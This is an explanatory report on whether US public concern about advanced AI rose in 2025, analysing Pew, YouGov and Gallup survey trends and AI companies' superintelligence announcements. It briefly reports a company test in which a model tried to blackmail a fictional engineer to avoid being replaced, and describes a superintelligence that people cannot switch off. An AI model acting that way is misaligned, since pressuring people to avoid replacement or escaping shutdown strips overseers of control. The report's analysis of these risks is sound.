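# Drivers of the 2025 resurgence of public concern about advanced AI

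## Where public worry about AI stood at the start of 2025

Public concern about artificial intelligence (AI) ranges from job losses to human extinction. It made headlines in 2023, quietened in 2024 and returned to ordinary conversation in 2025. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), an academic article critical of the trend, opens by describing a "dramatic resurgence" of claims that AI threatens human existence, and names the forecast "AI 2027" and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as drivers. Other observers variously credit company announcements, a public statement against superintelligence, teenage suicides linked to chatbots, fear for graduate jobs, disputes over data centers, worries about thinking skills and fake content, or a fight over state AI laws.

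Authors can issue more warnings about AI without the public becoming more worried, and some of the best surveys suggest that something like this happened. Most of the evidence and most of the disputes come from the United States, and the pattern may have been different in other countries.

### Chatbots, superintelligence and two kinds of harm

A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. The best known, ChatGPT, came out in November 2022. It runs on a general-purpose AI model, which can write, translate, code and answer questions instead of doing one fixed job. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that more than 100 experts helped guide, reports that at least 700 million people use the leading AI systems each week. Companies that build the most capable of these models are called frontier companies.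 The usual examples are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody had built it when 2025 began. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a similar definition in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a paper on whether countries might agree to halt its development, but they limit it to economically relevant tasks and concede that the field has not settled on a definition. So two people who both fear superintelligence may have rather different systems in mind.

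Catastrophic risk is the risk that advanced AI kills very large numbers of people or permanently takes control from humanity, with extinction as the extreme case. One example is a superintelligent system that pursues goals its makers never intended and that people can no longer switch off. Everyday harm is harm that people already experience or expect soon in ordinary life, such as a call-center worker losing a job to a chatbot.

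Catastrophic and existential risks differ in the scale and permanence of the harm, not in how intelligent the AI is. An AI model that helped a novice make a biological weapon would pose a catastrophic risk even if it were not superintelligent. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models could provide this kind of help.

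*Humanity in the Age of AI* separates observable risks, such as job displacement and concentration of power, from speculative ones, such as a misaligned superintelligence. It also discusses the argument by technology critics Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff that talk of an imminent machine takeover distracts the public and regulators from the economic power AI companies are already gathering. If they are right, more attention to catastrophe could mean less attention to everyday harms. But people alarmed by one danger may also become more willing to believe in others.

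### From the 2023 letters to the Paris summit

Two short texts set the terms of the argument in 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter published on 22 March by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The letter mixed catastrophic risks with more ordinary ones, raising propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control of civilization in consecutive questions. The second text dealt only with catastrophe. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced on 30 May a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it,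 but Meta's leaders did not. Governments moved quickly after that. In October, President Joe Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the federal government. In November, 28 countries and the European Union met in England and endorsed a text that the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which refers to the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

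Worry then eased, at least among people who write about technology. In May 2024, as the researcher Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI, the news site Axios ran *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (2024), which attributed the change partly to the public having grown used to the tools' limits and frustrations. In September Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers submit safety plans to the state's attorney general, as the broadcaster KQED reported. Newsom still affirmed the bill's safety aims, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). The blog Techdirt remembered a louder year, and *2024: AI Panic Flooded The Zone, Leading To A Backlash* described a campaign for prohibitions that discredited itself. By early 2025 governments were talking about competition. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order within days of taking office and on 23 January signed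 another, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made "global AI dominance" the goal of US policy. On 11 February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," as Nover (2025) reported in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*. More than 60 nations signed a pledge on responsible AI there, but the United States did not, according to *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). Three days later Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The change was somewhat smaller than the new name suggests, because the institute's remit still included chemical and biological weapons, though it dropped bias and free speech, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver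 Plan for Change*.

### Attention, salience and level of concern

None of this tells us what the public thought. Officials can lose interest in a danger while voters go on worrying about it, and the reverse happens too. "Public concern" itself runs together at least three quantities:

- **Attention** is how much people see, read, search for and talk about a subject.
- **Salience** is how high people rank an issue among all the problems they think important.
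- **Level of concern** is the share of people who say in a survey that AI worries them.

In a hypothetical town of 100 adults, 10 come across something about AI in a given week in January, 50 tell a pollster that AI worries them, and 2 rank it among the country's three most important problems. A lawsuit and a bestseller then bring AI into the local news, and by December 60 people come across the subject each week. The same 50 are still worried and the same 2 still rank AI in their top three, because everyone else cares more about rent, wages and hospitals. Attention has grown sixfold, but the level of concern and the salience of AI (how highly people rank it among the country's problems) have not changed. Salience can also change by itself. If rents fell, ten more of the worried 50 might put AI in their top three without worrying about it any more than they did in January.

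Attention is the easiest of the three to count. In June 2023 a blogger at the University of Nottingham searched a news database for articles that mention both AI and "existential risk" and found more than 2,000. That same year, for the first time, newspaper articles about the apocalypse mentioned AI more often than nuclear fears, according to The Conversation's *How apocalypse became a secular as well as religious idea*. These counts measure what newspapers print, which differs from what readers absorb. Read alone, they also overstate how much AI coverage was about catastrophe. In the Swedish press, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found a jump in AI articles from January 2023, but articles about short-term risks grew much more than those about long-term ones, and most articles made no central argument about risk. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), an analysis of news from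 six regions, found the heaviest emphasis on existential threats in Europe and the Middle East, at 9%. Much coverage doesn't specify the danger at all. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that unspecific references to "AI risks" and "AI dangers" increased after ChatGPT's release. Someone who reads such coverage for a year and then tells a pollster that AI is worrying could have almost any danger in mind.

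*AI as We Describe It* (2025) reviews earlier research which found that media exposure influences which regulatory issues people think are important. This is only a tendency, and the example of the invented town illustrates how it can fail.

Measured levels of concern about AI depend heavily on the question. In an April 2023 poll cited by Roussel and colleagues, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. In May, 61% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI threatens humanity's future. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that in July, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. These results could differ without anyone having changed their mind between April and July, since calling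 something a priority is easier than admitting to fear of it. Results also depend on who is asked. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024. Showing a trend requires asking the same question of the same kind of sample in different years.

Even then, people may change their minds while the line stays flat. If ten people in the town start to worry and ten others stop, the level stays at 50. The measure also counts someone who is mildly uneasy the same as someone who can't sleep from worry.

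### Three tests for a driver

A driver is an event, publication or condition that plausibly raised attention, salience or the level of concern. This definition is broad enough that many events of 2025 could be called causes, so three tests help narrow the list: timing, reach and mention.

The **timing** test is whether opinion moved after the event. It requires surveys in which people answered before and after that date. Pew Research Center (2025) published a survey about AI on 17 September 2025, one day after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* went on sale. Pollsters finish interviewing well before they publish, so that survey can't show any effect of the book's release. Several candidate drivers also fell within weeks of each other in the late summer and autumn of 2025, and a rise between July and November would fit all of them. Public worry could also have led to the books and articles,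 since publishers and editors choose subjects that already trouble their audience.

The cleanest evidence on timing comes from a small study in March 2026, in which Kestin and Soares polled a Harvard audience just before and just after an hour of talk and discussion about the same book. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the chance that AI development, if largely unimpeded, ends in human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates and six lowered them. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. An hour leaves little time for anything else to affect the estimates, but the study had no comparison group, some respondents may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and the speaker, Nate Soares, co-wrote both the book and the study.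 The audience was also not typical of the public. Its median estimate before the talk was about 50%, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%.

**Reach** is the number of people who encounter an event or a piece of media, which for the Harvard evening was about 180. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) notes from earlier research that news coverage can sway opinion, particularly on new technologies. The change in a country's level of concern equals the share of people reached multiplied by the share of those people who become worried (less any who are reassured). A headline seen by millions may therefore have little effect if few of them become worried. If one adult in 100 reads a book and one reader in five starts to worry, the national figure rises by 0.2 percentage points. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people, with a margin of error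 of about three points, would miss that rise. The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the news* studied the effect on people who are reached by asking participants to rate their concern from 0 to 10 before and after a single media item.

**Mention** is a test of whether people name a possible driver when asked why they worry. It is the most direct of the tests, but it relies on people knowing what moved them, and they often don't. Someone who heard a podcast host repeat the timetable from "AI 2027" may never have heard of the scenario, and will probably say that the machines are getting too clever. A document read by a few thousand officials and journalists could shape public opinion indirectly without anyone naming it. A common answer such as "jobs" may also be one that people give every year, in which case it explains why they worry but not why they would worry more in 2025.

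An event that passed all three tests would be a strong candidate for a driver, but passing wouldn't prove it, because another event could share its date, audience and vocabulary. An event that failed could still have been a driver. If growing familiarity with chatbots was calming people down, as Axios supposed in 2024, a frightening book or lawsuit might have kept concern from falling, and surveys would show no change. An experiment that showed a news story to a random half of its participants could isolate the story's effect on them, but not show how concern across a whole country would have changed that year without it.

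### Main events of 2025

- **Early January:** OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, writes that the company is turning its aim to superintelligence.
- **23 January:** President Trump signs the order on "global AI dominance".
- **11 February:** Vice President Vance speaks at the Paris AI summit.
- **14 February:** Britain renames its AI Safety Institute.
- **3 April:** The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes "AI 2027".
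- **28 May:** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns of heavy losses among entry-level office jobs.
- **June:** MIT researchers release a study of brain activity in people writing essays with ChatGPT.
- **30 June:** Meta creates Meta Superintelligence Labs.
- **1 July:** The US Senate votes to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- **6 August:** The city council of Tucson, Arizona, rejects a large data center project.
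- **26 August:** The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sue OpenAI.
- **16 September:** *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes on sale.
- **17 September:** Pew Research Center publishes its survey on AI's impact on people and society.
- **30 September:** OpenAI launches the Sora app for AI-generated video.
- **22 October:** The Future of Life Institute releases the Statement on Superintelligence.
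- **11 December:** President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.

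## Did public concern rise in 2025? What the surveys show

The longest-running American series on worry about AI hardly moved in 2025. Pew Research Center asks US adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) puts the share who were more concerned than excited at 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. Nearly all of the rise had happened by the summer of 2023, when Pew Research Center (2023) interviewed 11,201 adults a few months after that spring's two open letters. The 2021 wording was slightly different (AI Impacts, which keeps a list of AI polls, records it as "artificial intelligence computer programs"), but this matters little for the years since 2023.

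The only possible resurgence in this series is the two-point gain between June 2025 and June 2026. Pew interviewed 5,023 people in 2025 and 3,488 in 2026, and a two-point change between samples of that size could be due to chance.

Attention to AI rose in 2025, but no faster than in the previous two years. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 47% of adults in June 2025 said they had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 40% a year earlier. The share had been 26% in 2022 and 33% in 2023, so it grew by seven points every year, including 2024, supposedly a quiet year. Part of the growth may come from the way the question is worded, because someone who had heard a lot about AI by 2023 is unlikely to report in 2025 having heard only a little. The share can therefore rise even in a year when newspapers print less about AI.

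People's sense of how much they know about AI changed less clearly. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of respondents who said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI was 47% in April 2025 and 45% in March 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who call themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026.

### Young and old moved in opposite directions

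Pew's total stayed flat despite a large change by age group. The table uses data from McClain and Park to show the percentage of each age group who were more concerned than excited about AI.

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |
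| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |

Between 2024 and 2025, concern rose by eight points among adults under 30 but fell by four among those aged 50 to 64 and by three among those 65 and over. Adults under 30 are about a fifth of the adult population, so their increase added roughly 1.6 points to the national figure. Adults 50 and over are nearly half of the adult population, and their smaller declines subtracted about as much. The gap between the youngest and oldest adults narrowed from 20 points in 2024 to four in 2026.

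Young adults had also heard the most about AI. Kennedy and colleagues found that 62% of adults under 30 had heard a lot about it in 2025, up from 33% in 2022. Among people 65 and over, the share in 2025 was 32%. The oldest adults had heard the least but were the most concerned, so hearing about AI can't fully explain concern about it.

Each age group is only part of the sample, so its margin of error is larger than the total's. The pattern deserves confidence mainly because another pollster found something similar with a different question. Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Between 2023 and 2025, the share answering "more harm" fell from 40% to 31% nationally but rose from 30% to 36% among adults under 30, despite a dip to 27% in 2024. In 2026 it was 39% nationally and 47% among adults under 30.

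On the national figures alone, Gallup's 2025 survey shows the least pessimism of the three, and the rise comes afterwards. Going by this series alone, the resurgence would date to 2026.

### YouGov's rise in the first half of 2025

YouGov polls Americans about AI several times a year, so its results can show how opinion changed during 2025. In its poll of 27 November to 3 December 2024, 35% expected AI's effects on society to be positive and 34% expected them to be negative. The share expecting negative effects was 40% by early March, 41% in April and 47% in late June (YouGov, 2025).

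The share expecting negative effects then stopped rising. It was 45% in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the results sheet for 8–11 August, and 46% at the start of April 2026 in YouGov's *AI* (2026). The late June sample may also have been unusually pessimistic, since only 26% of it expected positive effects, compared with 32% six weeks later.

| YouGov poll | Expect negative effects on society | Expect positive effects on society | Worried that AI will end the human race | Describe their feelings as "concerned" |
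|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | – | – | 39% | 49% |
| Nov.–Dec. 2024 | 34% | 35% | 36% | 46% |
| March 2025 | 40% | 30% | 37% | 47% |
| June 2025 | 47% | 26% | 43% | – |
| August 2025 | 45% | 32% | – | – |
| March–April 2026 | 46% | 31% | 45% | 47% |

The YouGov question in the table's last column is the most similar to Pew's, and its results are just as flat. YouGov lets people pick any number of words for how they feel about advances in AI, and the share who picked "concerned" was 47% in both March 2025 and spring 2026. Again, the share changed in some age groups even though the total did not. Between those two polls, it rose from 29% to 39% among adults under 30 and fell from 66% to 53% among people 65 and over.

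Expectations about society changed along the same lines. The share of adults under 30 who expected AI to have negative effects on society rose from 26% in March 2025 to 44% in August, while the share among people 65 and over slipped from 54% to 48%. YouGov had only about 280 respondents under 30 in each poll, so the change in that group has a margin of error of around ten points, but the 18-point rise is well outside it. The share also rose among people who used AI at least weekly, from 17% in March to 27% in June, although this group had grown a little by then and may have gained some users who were more skeptical.

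Polling on whether AI might cause human extinction goes back further, and the earlier figures make the rise in 2025 look less dramatic. In two separate polls in April 2023, YouGov asked people how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In both, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The share fell to 43% that November and 39% in March 2024, according to YouGov (2024), and to 36% in December 2024. It was 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June, so the increase in 2025 returned it most of the way to its 2023 level. This series best fits the account that concern was high in 2023, fell in 2024 and rose again in 2025.

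In its account of the June poll, YouGov also reported that the share of workers who expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry had fallen since March. But the figures it gave were for August 2024 (48%) and June 2025 (31%), so they don't show that the fall happened in the spring. The share was back up to 41% by spring 2026. Still, Americans evidently didn't become more pessimistic about every effect of AI at once.

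### Is a rise from 37% to 43% more than noise?

YouGov interviewed 1,132 people in March 2025 and 1,112 different people in June. Because the samples differed, the share worried about extinction would have changed a little even if nobody had changed their mind. The question is whether this sampling variation could plausibly explain a six-point change.

For a simple random sample, the standard error of a percentage (roughly, the typical size of its error from chance) is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of people surveyed. This is √(0.37 × 0.63 / 1,132), or 1.4 percentage points, in March and √(0.43 × 0.57 / 1,112), or 1.5 points, in June. The errors in the two polls are independent, so the standard error of the change is √(1.4² + 1.5²), or about 2.1 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about four points, and the six-point rise is well above that.

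That calculation flatters the result, because YouGov's samples aren't simple random samples. Some groups answer less often than others, so YouGov gives their answers more weight, and a sample with uneven weights carries less information than its size suggests. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the results sheet for March, reports weights with a mean of one and a standard deviation of 0.921. A common approximation divides the sample size by one plus the square of that number:

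1,132 / (1 + 0.921²) ≈ 613

The March poll was about as precise as a random sample of 613 people, which matches the four-point margin of error that YouGov publishes for it. If the June weights were similarly uneven, the standard error of the change is 2.8 points and its margin of error is 5.5. The six-point rise is still slightly larger than that margin, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 11.5 points. If opinion had not changed, a gap this large would turn up about one time in 30.

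The common test of whether two polls' margins overlap is too strict, because it assumes that both polls erred by the full amount in opposite directions. The margins here do overlap, since 37 plus four is 41 and 43 minus four is 39.

Other considerations weaken the result. YouGov rounds to whole numbers, so the unrounded gap between the two polls could be nearer five points, which is less than the margin. YouGov also repeats dozens of questions, and among 20 questions on which opinion hadn't changed, one would be expected to pass this test by luck. People writing up polls pick out the numbers that moved. The formula also covers only chance. YouGov draws its respondents from people who signed up to take surveys, and they may differ from other Americans in ways that weighting doesn't fix.

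The neighboring polls are more persuasive than the test. Worry about extinction was 36% and 37% in the two polls before the rise and 43% and 45% in the two after it. Averaging each pair gives a gap of 7.5 points, with a margin of error of just under four points. Grouping the polls after seeing the results somewhat overstates the evidence, but a fluke in June would probably have disappeared by the following spring. The 13-point rise in negative expectations between December and June doesn't depend on this grouping, though the pessimistic June sample probably accounts for part of its size.

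### Why the pollsters got different answers

The surveys seem to disagree mostly because they ask different questions. Pew asks about a balance of feelings, YouGov asks for a forecast, and Gallup asks what AI does now. A person can feel wary of AI for years and only later conclude that it will harm society. That person's answer to YouGov would change while their answer to Pew stayed the same. YouGov's polls support this explanation. Between December 2024 and March 2025, the share expecting negative effects rose by six points, while the share calling themselves concerned rose by one. YouGov asked both questions in the same polls, so neither the panel nor the month can explain the difference.

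Answers also depend on whether a question is about AI's effects so far or its future effects. In the December 2024 poll, 34% thought AI's effects on society would be negative, but only 28% thought they had been negative so far. This may partly explain why Gallup's figure was low in 2025. People who were getting useful answers from a chatbot could think well of current AI and still dread future AI.

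Answer options also strongly affect the results. In 2026, 52% of Gallup's respondents chose "equal amounts" of harm and good, and 37% of Pew's felt equally concerned and excited. Verasight's *Americans are more concerned than optimistic about AI's impact* (2025) reports a December 2025 poll with no middle answer, in which 59% were more concerned and 35% more optimistic about AI's impact on America's future. Only 10% had told Pew in June that they were more excited than concerned. The questions were also worded differently, but many people in the middle seem to lean toward optimism when they have to choose.

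Smaller changes of wording may matter less. YouGov ran its second April 2023 poll in response to critics who thought the first had primed people by mentioning "profound risks" before asking about extinction. It reordered the questions, listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction and let people answer that it was impossible for AI to end humanity. Still, 46% were concerned about AI ending humanity. Yet only 43% in the same poll were concerned about the human race ending from any cause. YouGov attributes this to people being more likely to express worry about a specific cause when it is named, which is a reason to trust changes in the AI figure more than its level.

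The timing of the surveys explains some of the rest. Pew did its 2025 interviews from 9 to 15 June and didn't ask again until the following June, so a scare that rose and faded in between would not show up in its results. Quinnipiac polled over nearly the same period, in April 2025 and March 2026. The share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose 11 points between those polls, to 55%, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). With only those two dates, though, the rise could have happened in the summer, the autumn or the first weeks of 2026.

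Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, which gives nearly every adult a chance of selection, whereas YouGov relies on volunteers. This makes Pew the better guide to how many people are worried. The difference in recruitment matters less for tracking changes over time, as long as YouGov's volunteers differ from the public in the same way in each poll.

Two other projects came closer to Pew's result than to YouGov's. Rethink Priorities (2025), a research group, surveyed about 5,600 adults between February and April 2025 and compared them with a sample from July to September 2024. The share who worried "a fair amount" about AI's effects on their lives and society rose from 27% to 29%. A randomly chosen person from the 2025 survey would be more worried than one from the 2024 survey 51% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The equivalent figure for 2025 against April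 2023 was 59%. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) reports daily tracking of more than 10,000 Americans from April to August. The share who trusted AI to be safe, minus the share who didn't, fell from −43 to −46 points.

Nearly all of this evidence is American, and Americans are unusually worried. When Pew put its question to people in 25 countries in 2025, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited, compared with about half in the United States. A single round of interviews can't show whether concern was rising in the other countries too.

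### What rose, for whom and when

By the broadest measures, concern in the United States did not rise in 2025. It had risen in 2023 and stayed up. There was a resurgence in a narrower sense. Pew, Gallup and YouGov all found that adults under 30 became considerably more worried, and their worry continued to grow in 2026. In the first half of 2025, the share of Americans who expected AI to harm society also grew, and worry about extinction reversed most of its decline since 2023. Attention to AI increased too, though apparently no faster than in previous years.

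Salience is still an open question, because none of these pollsters asked people to rank AI against the country's other problems.

The timing of the rise narrows the list of possible drivers. The share expecting negative effects rose by 13 points, six of them by early March, before "AI 2027" appeared, and the rest by 30 June. The Raine family's lawsuit, the publication of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the launch of Sora and the Statement on Superintelligence all came later, so they can't have started the rise. Between August 2025 and April 2026, a period that includes all four, the share went from 45% to 46%. These events may have had more effect on young people, whose concern in Pew's surveys rose by another eight points between June 2025 and June 2026, or on worries that this question doesn't measure.

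## AI companies announce that superintelligence is their goal

The first company announcement of 2025 came early enough to fit the rise that YouGov measured between December and March. In an early January blog post, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025), wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and was beginning to aim beyond that, "to superintelligence in the true sense of the word". He acknowledged that this sounded like science fiction. OpenAI has historically defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, according to Time's coverage of the post.

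Altman had already written in September 2024 that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", which Fortune (2024) noted could mean five and a half years or nearly fourteen. After the January post, some fans took teasers from OpenAI employees as a sign that the company had already achieved superintelligence. By 20 January, Altman was telling them to lower their expectations, Fortune (2025) reported.

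On 10 June, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that OpenAI was above all "a superintelligence research company" and that "the takeoff has started". Takeoff is the field's word for a period in which AI speeds up its own development. As evidence, he made the milder claim that researchers were using AI tools to do AI research faster, which he called a "larval version" of AI improving itself.

That same week, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, for a superintelligence team (O'Brien, 2025, *Meta ramps up AI efforts*). At that price, the whole company was worth about $29 billion. On 30 June, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, put Wang in joint charge of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs and announced that Meta had hired 11 researchers from rival companies. Fortune (2025) also reported signing bonuses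 of up to $100 million, though that figure came from Altman, whose company was losing researchers to Meta.

In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated 30 July, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta would give everyone their own. He also wrote that it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, treated this caution as a possible retreat from the company's open releases.

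Two more statements appeared on 6 November. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, announced a superintelligence team there. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it treats the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic", and that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to control them. It also asked whether the whole field should slow down as AI comes closer to improving itself. In India, Rediff's *OpenAI WARNS Of Superintelligence Risks* (2025) described this as one of the company's starkest warnings yet.

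The companies used "superintelligence" to mean different things. Suleyman defined it as AI that goes far beyond human performance at all tasks, but proposed building specialized systems with limited autonomy. Even an excellent program that only diagnoses disease isn't superintelligent in the usual sense. Zuckerberg's letter described an assistant that uses a pair of glasses to see what its owner sees and helps the owner become a better friend. Someone reading the word in a headline could hardly tell whether a company was promising a medical tool, a gadget or a system that might take control from humanity.

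### Why a company's ambition might worry people

A warning about a product's dangers can be more believable from the company's leaders than from an activist, because people expect companies to play down such dangers and the leaders seem to have little to gain by raising them. AI company leaders gave many such warnings in 2025. Suleyman wrote that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he had met had a reassuring answer to how anyone would keep superintelligence safe. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%. The press also covered the companies' own reports of troubling behavior in tests, such as Anthropic's account in May of a model that tried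 to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced.

But company leaders had been saying such things for years. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and the heads of three frontier companies signed the extinction statement in 2023. Plaintiffs later quoted Altman's line alongside Amodei's 25% in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). These warnings may help explain why Americans worry about AI, but they are less helpful in explaining why anyone would have started worrying in 2025.

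The companies were more concrete about work. A machine that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks also outperforms them at the ones they are paid for, and company leaders discussed this openly in 2025. In May, Amodei warned of heavy losses among entry-level office jobs. In a June essay, Altman predicted "whole classes of jobs going away", but also a much richer world. Zuckerberg accused unnamed rivals of wanting to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on a "dole" of its output. People can believe and fear all of this even if they think talk of extinction is nonsense.

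Some evidence suggests that this kind of message affects people more. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilize them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. The study measured readiness to act, which isn't the same as worry. The researchers work partly for organizations that want the public to press for AI regulation, but such campaigners would have had good reason to welcome a finding that extinction risk mobilizes people.

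The announcements may also have bothered people because nobody had consulted them. Altman wrote in June that the industry was "building a brain for the world", and that the sooner the world started a conversation about the limits on such systems, the better, but he also wrote that the takeoff had already begun. Suleyman opened his essay by asking what kind of AI the world really wants, a question he thought was getting too little attention, and then answered it with the kind of superintelligence his new team was going to build. A person could accept every reassurance in both essays and still object to having had no say. The Statement on Superintelligence, released in October, took up this objection by demanding a prohibition until, among other things, the public agreed.

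### What surveys show about trust in developers

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which employs some of the researchers behind the message test, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Of those surveyed, 42% said that AI developers do not have the public's safety in mind, while 33% said that they do. Thirty-one percent were confident that AI will benefit humanity (Trippenbach et al.).

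OpenAI's promise to build superintelligence carefully may calm people who trust the company, but those with this kind of distrust will mainly hear that it is building superintelligence. The survey ran only once, in the middle of the year, so it can't show whether the announcements created the distrust. In the United States, the Civiqs tracking poll showed little change in trust in AI itself between April and August.

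The same five-country survey gives some evidence on salience, which the big American pollsters had left open. When people ranked problems by importance, the use of AI came below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues note that earlier surveys had similar results, even though news about AI has grown hugely since then. They also found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout, and that searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. By then Altman had published both essays and Zuckerberg had published his letter.

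Hardly any surveys cover the goal of building superintelligence. The main questions from Pew, Gallup and YouGov are about AI in general. The Future of Life Institute commissioned a poll about superintelligence for the October statement, but one poll can't show whether opinion changed. People may have turned sharply against the companies' goal during 2025 without the main survey series recording it.

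The timing of the early announcements fits the rise in concern fairly well. Altman's January post came before the March YouGov poll that found more people expecting AI to harm society. His June essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, and the Scale deal came before the late June poll that found another jump. Zuckerberg's July letter and the two November statements came after the rise had stopped. But other possible causes date from the same months as the early announcements. President Trump's order on AI dominance also came in January, "AI 2027" came out in April, and Amodei warned about jobs two weeks before *The Gentle Singularity*.

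Limited reach is a bigger problem for this explanation. Nearly 600,000 people read the June essay, according to Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026). Even if all of them had been American adults, they would have been fewer than one in 400, and if a fifth of them had started to worry, the national figure would have risen by less than 0.05 percentage points. News coverage brought the essay to more people, and the sums Meta was paying were the sort of detail people repeat. But stories about Meta's recruitment were mostly about money and rivalry, and a reader could follow them closely without finding any reason to be afraid.

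### The case for building it

The companies mostly presented superintelligence as a way to solve existing problems. Suleyman's best example was Microsoft's diagnostic system, which solved 85% of the difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* sets its readers. Human doctors solve about 20% at most and order many more expensive tests. He also predicted cheap and abundant renewable energy before 2040. OpenAI's examples included drug development, materials science, climate modeling and personalized education.

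The medical example supports building specialized AI, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is needed. A hospital could use an excellent diagnostic program without anyone building a machine that outperforms humans at everything, and Suleyman himself argued that specialized systems pose less severe problems of control. The best reply is in Altman's June essay, which looked forward to AI doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or even a month. If the largest benefits come from discoveries across all of science, specialized tools may not deliver them. The disagreement is then about how much of the benefit requires a general system, which none of the 2025 statements tried to estimate.

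Abundance also raises the question of who gets it. Altman conceded in a February post that the balance of power between capital and labor "could easily get messed up", and that technology doesn't bring equality by itself. He suggested giving everyone on Earth a budget of computing power as one remedy. In June he said he expected the world to become rich enough to consider policies it could never afford before, though people about to lose their jobs might reasonably want to see those policies first.

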